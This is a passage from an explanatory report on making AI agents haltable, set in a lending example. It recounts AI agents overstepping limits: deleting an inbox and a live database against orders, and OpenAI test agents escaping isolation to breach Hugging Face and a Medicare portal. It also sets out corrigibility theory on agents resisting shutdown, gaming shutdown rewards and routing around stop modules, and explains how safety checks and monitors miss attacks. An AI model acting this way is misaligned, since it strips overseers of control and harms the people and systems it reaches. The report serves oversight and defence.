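false alarms = 2,880 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 29

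Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. After a week of this, the half-asleep officer on call would be restarting the agent much as the testers clicked "approve". The overnight stops would also lose the lender money, because by the earlier arithmetic a stop is worth its £6,000 cost only if the chance of a real fault is above about 3 percent. To reach that point, the lender would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. Alternatively, the rule could pause only payments, which would cost £600 and be worthwhile even at the original false alarm rate.

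Rules also miss things. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's check with attacks designed to get past it, the check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### An inbox and a database

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She trusted it because it had done well on a small test inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She told it to confirm with her before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox without asking.

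She noticed the problem as it was happening and decided at once to stop the agent. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her 23 February post, in which she wrote that she "had to RUN" to the computer. She ended the agent on the Mac mini where it was running. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* gives her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction during compaction, when the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits.

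All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and nobody has published how many minutes it took. The accounts differ on whether the agent deleted emails or only tried to. Either way, Yue had the knowledge and authority to stop it, but the stop that worked was on the Mac mini and she was somewhere else. The same thing would happen to an on-call officer whose laptop could message the lending agent but not end its process.

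In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin posted that a coding agent on the platform Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin had authority over the agent and had used it in advance by telling the agent to make no changes. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the deletion was finished by the time he knew about it. He needed a freeze that the software enforced. Replit's chief executive later announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

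### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The largest incident so far began at OpenAI, which was testing how well unreleased models could attack software in an isolated environment. The agents got out, communicated through a message board they had improvised, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The dates of the attack come from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

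| Date | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Detection, which goes no further |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage, clear up the affected system and let the tests resume | Partial response |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack outside systems, including Hugging Face's | Harm |
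| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | Detection by the victim |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the test runs | Detection, decision and first stop |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face and blocks the test from running | Wider stop |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the model family has shut down | Apparent completion |
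| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it | Wider stop |
| 29 July | Staff find one more version of the model in use and shut it down | Last known stop |

Ten days passed between the start of the attack and the alert, and another ten between the alert and the last shutdown. The staff believed on 23 July that they had shut everything down, but another version turned up on 29 July. It was handling little traffic, and OpenAI doesn't report that it did any harm.

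OpenAI's main problem was that the people who could act didn't know enough. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

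OpenAI had software that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. When OpenAI later ran it on the records, it flagged the activity very effectively. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Authority was probably unclear as well, given that OpenAI later wrote clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The stop partly worked. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert, but it took much longer to find everything else that used the model.

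One person could not have kept up with these agents by reading their actions and messages. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions, and the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). That is about two actions a minute, the same rate as in the worked example, so spending three minutes reviewing each action would have required six people working at once, around the clock. About 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 583 hours to read them, or more than 14 working weeks.

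Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by agents that spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company couldn't stop the agents because they ran on someone else's computers, so it could only shut them out. AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm, and AI tools then analysed the attackers' log in hours, when people would usually have taken days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the signal existed before anyone was awake, or at work, to receive it.

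### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review of its records after that incident turned up an earlier one in Australia. An internal agent without the usual safeguards had been researching medical spending. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the government released in parliament on 23 November, with all times in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

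- 19 June, between about four and five in the morning: the agent enters the portal.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, 54 days after the access.
- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Another 29 days have passed.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: the agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check of the inbox.
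- 14 September: after a weekend, the team starts checking whether the weakness is real.

The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI told the government it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

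Here too, neither side knew about the problem in time to act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese pointed out in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the agent had met refusals from the portal on its way in. Any of those refusals could have been a warning if someone had been watching for it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach. Even a perfect stop button would have made no difference by August, because the access had ended long before.

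Roughly the last month of this story, from 12 August to mid-September, is about telling the victim. The usual definition of time to halt leaves this step out, but an agent can stop within seconds and still leave someone else's system open to the next visitor. The lender would want a list of the organisations its agent deals with, including a security contact at each who reads messages the same day.

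### How far these cases carry over

A lender can reasonably doubt that its agent would behave like OpenAI's. The agents in the July tests were unusually capable, had instructions to attack software, and ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI gives its customers. Many of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT product's harness and instructions. A lender's agent that reads payslips is much less likely than the test agents to break into another company.

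The organisational failures don't depend on how capable the model is. One team notices something odd in May, but the people handling an incident in July don't hear about it. Monitoring exists but doesn't cover the system that goes wrong. An email sits in an inbox until the next afternoon, just before the weekend. The same failures could happen at the lender, where the agent's misread payslips would attract even less attention than an outage did. OpenAI had security engineers, outside investigators and full records of what its agents had been doing, and it still took ten days from the alert to the last shutdown.

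Yue's and Lemkin's cases apply most directly because both involved publicly available products doing ordinary work, and neither agent was trying to get around a security test. But each is a single anecdote told by the person affected, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

### Does an automatic stop count as human oversight?

If people are this slow, the lender will want to rely on a rule. Suppose the head of lending sets a limit of 20 loans an hour, and software stops the agent when it reaches the limit. No person decides anything at that moment, but the lender might still argue that a person is overseeing the agent.

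One argument for this view is that the head of lending decided how much lending is too much, and the software only carries out her decision, more reliably than she could at 3 a.m. Article 14 also lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, and it requires oversight to be effective. Oversight by a person who catches one dangerous action in seven is hard to call effective. EU trading law already relies on preset limits of this kind.

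Some legal commentators also accept oversight at this distance. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, describes a form where people control only the system's aggregate behaviour. For instance, those overseeing software that decides on pay rises would make sure its results stay within a set level of parity, without analysing individual decisions. A limit on loans per hour is the same kind of control.

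On the opposing view, oversight means responding to what the agent is doing, and the head of lending did her thinking before anything happened. The text on the European Commission's page requires that people, not the software, be able to disregard an output in any particular situation. A limit can't do that, because it covers only the situations someone thought of in advance. It would never trigger for an agent that approved the wrong people at 19 loans an hour. The person who set it may also have left the company years ago.

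No regulator has had to decide the question under Article 14, because the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The second view fits the wording better if the lender relies on the rule alone. Unless an officer can stop the agent when the rule doesn't trigger, the overseers lack the ability to intervene that point (e) describes. But the Article doesn't prevent the lender from adding an automatic stop as well, and without one it would be hard to call oversight effective for an agent that acts every 30 seconds.

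The lender's position would be strongest if the officers on duty knew what the limit is and why, could tighten it, could halt the agent themselves at any hour, and were paged whenever the limit halted it automatically. They should also decide whether the agent restarts. If the software resets the counter on the hour and the agent resumes lending, the limit has delayed the loans without giving anyone a chance to review them.

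## Does the halt depend on the agent's cooperation?

A typed "stop" works only if the lending agent cooperates. Its process can be ended from outside without that cooperation, unless the agent has already interfered with the means of stopping it. For example, an agent with rights in the lender's directory could already have created a second identity. Theorists have studied why software might do this and whether its designers can remove the incentive.

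### Why an agent might avoid a shutdown

The usual argument is that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. Suppose an agent picks whichever action makes its goal most likely, and its goal is to clear tonight's queue of loan applications. If someone shuts it down at midnight, it won't finish the queue, so disabling the off switch makes success more likely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a designer can create this incentive by accident.

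Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, named the property that designers would want instead. A corrigible agent cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though it has a default incentive to resist. At a minimum:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
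- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new agents. A corrigible lending agent would start only sub-agents that also obey a stop.

Writing down a goal that produces this behaviour is hard. Suppose the agent earns 100 points for clearing the queue, and its designers add a reward for shutting down when somebody presses the button. With a reward of 20 points, the agent does better by preventing the press, while with 500 it does better by provoking one, perhaps by approving absurd loans until an officer reacts. The reward has to match what the agent would have earned if nobody had pressed the button, so that the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent a press.

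Soares and colleagues analysed a formula that keeps an agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed, even as circumstances change, and found two faults. An indifferent agent won't give up anything, however small, to make sure that its sub-agents obey the button. It also gains by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever things go badly. In their example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. The formula assigns a shutdown the value that the agent expects if nobody presses the button. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula assigns the whole plan a value of 10.

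They knew of no solution that met all their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to meet most of them for any goal, with an extension to cover new agents.

How much of this applies to a lender is debatable. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to program to shut down. The problem starts when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking people out of pressing the button or building a new agent without a shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also argues that an agent won't necessarily try to stay on just because staying on helps with a goal. It may have several goals, including respecting what people want, and nobody can predict its behaviour without knowing how it weighs them.

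Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. That claim needs much stronger evidence than the lender's concern, which is only that its agent might interfere with a single attempt to stop it. The lender can't rule that out, because it doesn't know whether the model would put processing a queue of applications ahead of obeying an order to stop.

### The off-switch game

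*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the agent unsure what people want, rather than rewarding it for shutting down. A person's decision to switch it off then gives it useful information.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot knows only the probabilities of its possible values. The robot aims to do what is best for the human and has three choices. It can act at once without consulting her, propose the action and wait while she decides, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

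Suppose the lending agent is about to release a loan that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the average result is

E[*U*] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it waits for an officer who never makes mistakes, she lets the good loan through and stops the bad one:

E[max(*U*, 0)] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent gains 4 by leaving the decision to the human, so it has a reason to keep the off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

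Real officers make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, she blocks some good loans and lets some bad ones through, and waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

| Officer's error rate | Waiting is worth | Acting is worth | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Waiting |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Waiting |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Acting |

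Waiting is better only while *e* is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The same comparison of error rates applies whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size. An agent that is 95 percent sure of a loan should wait only for an officer who errs less than 5 percent of the time, and an agent that is completely sure should wait only for one who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of driving, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

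An officer's mistakes may also all be in the same direction. If approval fatigue leads her to approve everything, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting. The agent then gains nothing by asking her, and it has a reason to bypass her if waiting reduces its payoff at all. Even with a more careful officer, a delay that reduced the payoff by 1 would lower the acceptable error rate from 0.4 to 0.3.

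A designer can't avoid this problem by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, especially if it has many actions to choose from. If the lender used a very deferential agent, its lending would be slower and worse.

### Objections to the game

The off-switch game assumes that the agent is already trying to do what is best for the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), if an agent treats its goal as settled, a person's power to override it is only a disadvantage to the agent. That paper accepts the off-switch result for an agent that has good reason to be uncertain about its goal and correctly models humans as the source of that goal.

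Uncertainty about how to achieve a goal doesn't make an agent accept being halted. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction and isn't sure how. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Similarly, a lending agent told to maximise completed loans could be unsure which letters persuade applicants but certain that more loans are better.

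*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can make a system ignore an order to shut down. In CIRL, the framework behind the game, a system treats a person's behaviour as evidence of what she wants. In the paper's example, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. In one case in ten, a sign error makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. It then ignores the order, because nothing it learns about the human makes stopping look better. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5 percent of the time, which takes 2.5 off the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the system does more harm than good overall.

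If designers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it does anything else. Her payoff is 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.9. But when Carey gives the faulty system a route that avoids the point where the shutdown button works, it takes that route, and the average payoff is negative again.

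An agent may also know things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that it can then be best for the agent to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its aims. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

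| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse whenever she has the old version, because a crash loses more than a success gains. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 under the best plan, in which the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. Giving the human more information doesn't necessarily make the assistant ask more often, and in some cases it makes the assistant defer less. The lender's agent could also have reason to act without asking if it reads whole payslips and the officer sees only one income figure.

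Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the human is the agent's only source of information in their game. With another source, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might be unsure that it will learn people's actual preferences.

A defender of the game can reply that these objections are mostly requirements for designers, who should represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, test for errors and give the human a good view of the facts. That is a reasonable research programme for a company that builds models. But the lender can't check whether any of these conditions holds for the model it rents, so it can't count on the agent having a reason to cooperate.

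### Safe interruptibility

An agent might also learn from experience to avoid interruptions, because they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Because the robot learns to treat these interruptions as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

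"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes making an interruption a temporary override of the agent's behaviour that doesn't affect what it learns. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how good each action is in each situation. It updates each estimate using the best action available next, even if the agent does something else. A forced stop changes what the agent does next but not which action is best, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent takes next, even if that action is forced, so interruptions distort its estimates.

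Orseau and Armstrong show this with an agent that can earn a reward of 1 per step in a place where people interrupt it, or 0.9 per step in a place where they don't. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions the first option is worth 2 in total and the second 1.8. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time, the first option is worth at most 1.75, and the learning algorithm Sarsa learns to choose the second. A small change to Sarsa prevents this by updating its estimate, during an interruption, with an action the agent would have chosen for itself.

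The proofs behind this guarantee allow some presses of the button to fail early on, because an agent that people always interrupt at the same point may never explore what lies beyond it. The chance that a press works rises towards certainty over time. Such failures may be acceptable for a robot in training, but not for an agent that is releasing bad loans.

None of this shows that today's language-model agents accept interruption. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite set of situations that the agent visits repeatedly, and a lending agent's documents and emails don't fit that assumption. Developers usually train language models to predict text and then adjust them with methods closer to policy search, for which Orseau and Armstrong left the question open. Their work also concerns what an agent learns from interruptions. The lending agent may learn nothing from one stop and still work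 around the next because it has instructions to clear the queue by morning.

Some recent models have acted against shutdown in tests, according to *ShutdownMod* (2026) and earlier studies that Thorstad reviews. Thorstad, however, considers the evidence too limited to support predictions of catastrophe.

### No rights over its own stop path

A halt that works only if the agent agrees is weaker than one that people enforce from outside, because the fault that makes someone want to stop the agent may also affect how it responds. The lender can't change the model's goals, but it can decide what the agent's identity is allowed to do. That identity should hold no rights over the agent's own stop path, meaning the accounts, permissions, software and people through which an order to stop takes effect. Four kinds of right matter most:

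- **Its own permissions.** An agent that can grant itself access can undo a restriction as soon as an administrator imposes it.
- **Its logs.** If it can delete entries, officers won't know which payments to check after a halt.
- **Its restart rules.** If it can edit a timer, it can arrange to start again after an engineer has ended its process.
- **New identities.** An identity that the agent created yesterday will keep working after an administrator disables the original.

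Carey reaches a similar conclusion from theory. He argues for a small, simple shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, with code that engineers could ideally verify. He also wants the system to have no incentive to remove the module. Access rights can't eliminate that incentive, but they can leave the agent unable to act on it.

The off-switch game shows why this helps. Suppose the payment system requires an officer's approval to release a loan, and the agent can't change that setting. The agent can then only wait for her decision, which is worth 6 − 10*e*, where *e* is her error rate, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Waiting is now the better choice until her error rate reaches 0.6, and above that the agent does best to switch itself off. Because it can't bypass her in either case, her power to refuse the loan no longer depends on the agent's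 estimate of her error rate.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system smarter than people might find a way around limits that look solid. They would rather remove the incentive to resist. This is a good argument against relying on access rights to contain a very capable system, but it doesn't justify leaving a lending agent with rights it doesn't need.

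### Checking the lending agent's permissions

The lender can apply the rule by reviewing every right the agent's identity has. The rights below are plausible for an agent that a busy team set up quickly.

| Right | Does its job need it? | Possible effect on a stop | What the lender should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request loan payments | Yes | None, unless the same role can change limits or holding times | Keep the requests and remove access to the settings |
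| Order credit reports | Yes | None | Keep it |
| Send letters and emails | Yes | It could flood the inbox that receives alerts | Allow messages to applicants only |
| Start the payslip sub-agent | Yes | A sub-agent with its own identity could outlast it | Have a separate program start sub-agents, and only while the agent's identity is active |
| Write to its log | Yes | It could erase what it did | Let it add entries but not change or delete them |
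| Edit its timer and number of copies | No | It could restart itself | Remove it |
| Manage identities in the directory | No | It could create a second identity, or use an unexpired token to re-enable its own | Remove it |
| Change the gateway's rules | No | It could reopen a route that an administrator had closed | Remove it |

The agent can do its whole job without the last three rights, so removing them doesn't slow its lending. Thorstad argues that technical strategies for making agents accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax" on their performance. Removing these rights instead makes more work for staff, who have to change the timer or add a copy themselves when the agent is busy.

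A list of the agent's direct rights can miss things it may be able to change that control its stop path. Suppose the scheduler that starts the agent reads its settings each night from a shared folder where the agent also saves its reports. The agent has no rights over the scheduler, but it can change its own start time by rewriting the settings file. To find such routes, an administrator can list everything the agent can change, then everything those things can change in turn, and continue until nothing new appears. If any part of the stop path is on the list, she has to block the agent's route to it.

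The same check matters when a company has several agents. If one agent maintains the servers and another manages accounts, each might be able to restore the other after a halt, even if neither has rights over its own stop path. If an agent's job is to administer other systems, the lender would have to keep that agent's stop path under separate administrator accounts that no agent can use. This is more work than the lending agent needs, and it may be a good reason for a small firm not to give an agent that job.

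The agent should keep the ability to ask for a halt when it meets something it can't handle, as the cyber agencies' fail-safe advice requires. Only a person should be able to restart it.

Even perfect permissions leave gaps. A software flaw could let the agent do more than they allow, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped an environment meant to isolate them. The directory also won't show a key that somebody pasted into a configuration file, or rights that the agent holds in a vendor's system.

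The agent can influence people even if it has no rights over their accounts. If the officer on call reads the agent's own explanation of the night's approvals before deciding whether to stop it, a mistaken but convincing explanation could delay her as much as a broken switch would. She needs the payslips and payment records from a source that the agent can't edit.

The lender still benefits when the agent cooperates in a controlled stop. If the agent doesn't tidy up before the outside timer ends its process, the credit officers have more work to do.

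## How can an organisation show that its halt works?

Suppose the lender has written a stop procedure, trained five credit officers to use it and removed the agent's rights over its own stop path. If an auditor asks whether the halt works, the lender could most easily hand over the procedure, perhaps with a screenshot of the button. These documents would show that somebody designed a halt, but not that the button still reaches every part of the agent after six months of changes, or that the officer on duty tonight can log in.

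Testing a halt can reveal problems that reading the procedure is unlikely to. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, an article from an industry association, several heads of security report that testing a kill switch revealed AI services that couldn't be stopped immediately. Staff first had to isolate them in a series of steps. These are anecdotes about unnamed companies. SANS, which trains security staff, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did so "for real rather than on paper".

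### The stand-down drill

In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders a running agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access and takes no further action. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes the drill for any organisation considering agents, especially in national security or critical infrastructure. The agent should get no access to systems until it has passed the drill.

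Both checks are necessary, because an agent without access may still be running, and an idle one may still hold working credentials.

Taken literally, the proposal has a practical problem, because an agent with no access has no access to revoke. The lender can avoid this by testing the halt on a copy of the agent that can reach only imitation payment and mail systems.

The drill should also show that the halt doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The lender can check this by repeating the drill with a test agent instructed to keep clearing the queue whatever anyone types. Even if that agent stops, a much more capable one might get around the halt. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

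Homeland Security Newswire also recommends drilling agents together if they work together, because tests of single agents could have missed how OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. The lender's problem would probably be more mundane. Suppose a second agent maintains the servers and restarts any program that has died. Each agent would pass a drill by itself, and the lending agent would stay stopped. With both running, the maintenance agent would find the lending agent's dead process two minutes later and restart it.

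*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece by Tsipursky for network operators, describes a more detailed version. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a notice waiting to go to a supplier. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Because Tsipursky doesn't accept a green light on a dashboard as proof, staff then check for themselves whether the queued actions and the sub-agents' tasks stopped, whether the credentials still work, and whether the logs captured what happened.

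Stopping the agent halfway through its work makes this a better test, since an idle agent is easy to stop. Tsipursky adds a second test, in which the agent must summarise a document containing a malicious instruction, such as a request to forward records to a strange address. This mainly tests whether the agent can resist an attack, but it would also be a realistic way to start a halt drill.

### A drill at the lender

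The lender gives a test copy of its agent some invented applicants, and sends the copy's payments to an account the lender owns. It also plants a fault that makes the copy approve applicants whose payslips carry somebody else's name. The copy's decisions appear on the officers' screens among the real ones, and only two people know about the drill. All the timings in this example are invented.

| Time | What happens | Stage | Minutes |
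|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 p.m. | The copy approves the first bad loan | | |
| 2.12 p.m. | An officer notices the wrong name on a payslip | Detection | 12 |
| 2.15 p.m. | She decides to stop the agent | Decision | 3 |
| 2.16 p.m. | She gives the order at the console | Trigger | 1 |
| 2.21 p.m. | The last system starts to refuse the agent | Propagation | 5 |
| 2.23 p.m. | The last payment under way goes through | Completion | 2 |

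The time to halt is 23 minutes, so at two calls a minute the agent can make up to 46 calls before it stops. The actual number is probably slightly lower, because in the last two minutes the agent only finishes work it has already started.

The lender can now compare possible improvements:

| Change | Time to halt | Most calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 minutes | 46 |
| The officer gives the order instantly | 22 minutes | 44 |
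| Work in progress ends instantly | 21 minutes | 42 |
| The officer decides instantly | 20 minutes | 40 |
| The order reaches every system instantly | 18 minutes | 36 |
| The officer notices in half the time | 17 minutes | 34 |
| A rule detects the fault in one minute and gives the order itself | 8 minutes | 16 |

Halving detection time saves more time than perfecting any other single stage. The automatic rule saves the most time because it shortens detection by 11 minutes and removes the decision and trigger stages.

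Whether 23 minutes is good enough depends on how much the lender can afford to lose. Eurasia Review proposes a standard for military systems that requires people to be able to contain an unauthorised action within the time the mission requires. The lender could set its limit in money. If a bad £5,000 loan goes out every ten minutes and the lender will accept a loss of £15,000, it has 30 minutes, so 23 minutes is good enough.

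This pass applies only to the fault tested, though. A wrong name on a payslip is easy to see, but the officers in the earlier example took six hours to notice that the sub-agent was misreading payslips. With the other four stages unchanged, halting would take 371 minutes in that case and allow up to 742 calls. The lender should therefore plant both subtle and obvious faults, and report the results separately.

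If everyone knows about the drill in advance, detection and decision take no time. The lender could then truthfully tell its board that it had halted the agent in eight minutes, even though it had tested only about a third of the process, so an auditor should ask when the timing began.

A single successful drill is also weak evidence that the halt works reliably. If the halt failed in 22 percent of attempts, twelve monthly drills in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the lender would need 59 successes in a row. Putting credit officers through 59 surprise drills is impractical, but software can use the copy to test every step after the halt order each night. The drills with people can then focus on whether somebody notices the problem, decides to halt the agent and reaches the control.

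Drills on a test copy will miss anything that exists only in the live agent, such as the key that an engineer pasted into its configuration in March. The lender should therefore also halt the live agent once or twice a year, at a quiet hour with officers ready to take over its work. It should repeat the drill on the copy whenever it changes the model, the tools or the credentials. Tsipursky says a successful test can justify carefully expanding the agent's permissions, while a failed one should lead to a repair before any expansion.

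### Other measures of a halt

An agent can halt quickly on the clock while one of its credentials keeps working. The lender can measure this as a share:

share of access cut = routes that refuse the agent after the halt ÷ routes that worked before it

Suppose a lender's agent could reach the payment system, the mail system, the customer database, the document store and the credit bureau. After the halt, a tester presents the agent's credentials to all five, and only the credit bureau still accepts them, so 80 percent of the systems refuse them. The figure would be the same if only the payment system still accepted them, which would be far worse, so the lender should list the failures next to the figure.

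The share is accurate only if the list of routes is complete. If the lender forgets a sixth credential, it could report 100 percent while the agent still has access. SANS's quick check for this is to pick a service account at random, find out what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach, and time how long this takes.

The lender should also count the agent's actions after the order. In the drill, the officer gave the order at 2.16 p.m. and the last action finished seven minutes later, so at two calls a minute there could be up to 14. The count has to come from the payment system, the mail system and any other system that received the requests, because the harness may stop logging before its sub-agents stop acting. The count need not be zero, since a controlled stop lets the agent finish some payments, but the lender should be able to show that it meant to allow each one. The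 systems' clocks also have to agree with the one used to time the order, because an error of one minute would put two calls on the wrong side of it.

Some drills should take place when the human principal, here the head of lending, is unreachable. SANS asks whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. Suppose the lender meets its time limit in six of six drills when she is at work, but in only two of six when she isn't. The overall rate of 67 percent would not show that the halt depends on one person.

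The last measure is whether the agent restarts safely. After the drill, staff should check that it hasn't sent any payment twice, resumed a task that an officer already finished by hand, or come back with more access than before. The Cloud Security Alliance article advises security teams to know what evidence they need before they restore an agent's autonomy. At the lender, the person from risk who approves the restart could sign a record of these checks.

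Until then, people have to do the agent's work, and they may be out of practice. *Proving Human Fallback Before AI Runs the System* gives the example of hospitals that use AI to sort alarms and flag abnormal test results. If the tools go offline and clinicians haven't kept up their manual skills, care slows down when delays are most dangerous for patients. The lender could test its loan officers by leaving the agent off for a whole morning and counting how many urgent loans they complete on time.

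### Findings from a production system

The identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe is similar to the lending agent. A main agent ran several sub-agents in a fixed order to verify documents, fetch credit bureau data and decide whether an applicant needed further checks. The system resolved roughly four in five cases on the same day and passed the rest to human reviewers.

The company's identity system couldn't limit a credential to one agent's task, so staff gave the agents production service accounts with far more permissions than any task required. The company's access review assumed that each account belonged to an employee with a job description, so it found permissions that no role justified. These counted as a finding whether or not anyone had misused them. Guda and colleagues argue that a regulated firm must be able to show an auditor that the agent couldn't have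 exceeded its mandate. Excess permissions also make a halt harder to prove, because each one is another route that somebody has to close and test.

The logs were also flawed because they omitted the customer's case number. They recorded the agents' tool calls well enough for debugging, but an auditor who started from a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find the document retrievals and policy checks behind the decision.

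To fix this, the team required every tool call to carry a case identifier and logged each response with it. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the whole chain of calls from the identifier alone. This took considerable work, because the team had to change every existing tool to accept the identifier and then retest it. An organisation that is still building its tools would do better to include the identifier from the start.

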